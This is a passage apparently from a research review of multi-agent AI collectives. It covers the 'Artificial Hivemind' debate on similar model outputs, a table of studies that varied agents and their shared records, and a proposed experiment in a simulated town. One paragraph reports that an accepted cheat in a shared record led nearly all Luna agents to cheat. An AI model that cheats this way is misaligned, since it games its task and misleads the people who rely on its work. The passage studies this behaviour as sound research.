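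The similarity of open-ended answers is more controversial. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models respond to the same creative requests in strikingly similar ways. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that its best-known example, that metaphors about time fell into just two clusters, was wrong. They also objected to using the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained under a stricter standard, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

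Models that make the same mistakes can still behave very differently. An accepted cheat led nearly all of the Luna agents to cheat, but none of the Claude Opus 5.5 agents did. General measures of similarity therefore can't show whether a particular swap is demanding. A better test would be to give both models the decision in question without any group goal and see whether they choose differently. In the co-operative's case, a model that prefers the local firm and one that prefers the national firm would make a much better pair than two that choose the lowest price.

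### The missing combination

The table shows what each of the main studies varied among the members and in the circumstances they shared.

| Study | Change in the members | Change in what they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Six models | Whether the record contained an accepted cheat |
| Liu | New copies of the same model | How much of the record each newcomer received |
| Choi and colleagues | A different model takes over | Whether the history was complete, pruned or summarised |
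| Menon and colleagues | A different model takes over | The goal in a single agent's instructions |
| Ashery and colleagues | Four models, and committed minorities | The convention everyone started with |
| Kim and colleagues | Nine models, and one to nine agents | How the agents were organised |

Only Menon and colleagues changed a goal, and it was one the researchers had given to a single agent. Vaid's study and Ashery and colleagues' study both used groups and combined different models with different group-level conditions. But those conditions were an example of cheating in the first study and a choice of letter in the second, rather than goals. So there is good evidence that an AI collective's conduct can depend on its records as well as its members, but no direct evidence yet that a goal the collective has adopted keeps guiding it after its members change.

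The platform described in *Emergence World* (2026) would suit an experiment of this kind. It has five versions of a simulated town with the same ten characters, tools and map. In each of four versions, all the characters run on one developer's model, and the fifth version uses a mixture. An administrator manages proposals in the town. Researchers could run each version twice, having the characters adopt a different goal each time, and change the models halfway through. A third run, in which the town adopts neither goal, would serve as a control.
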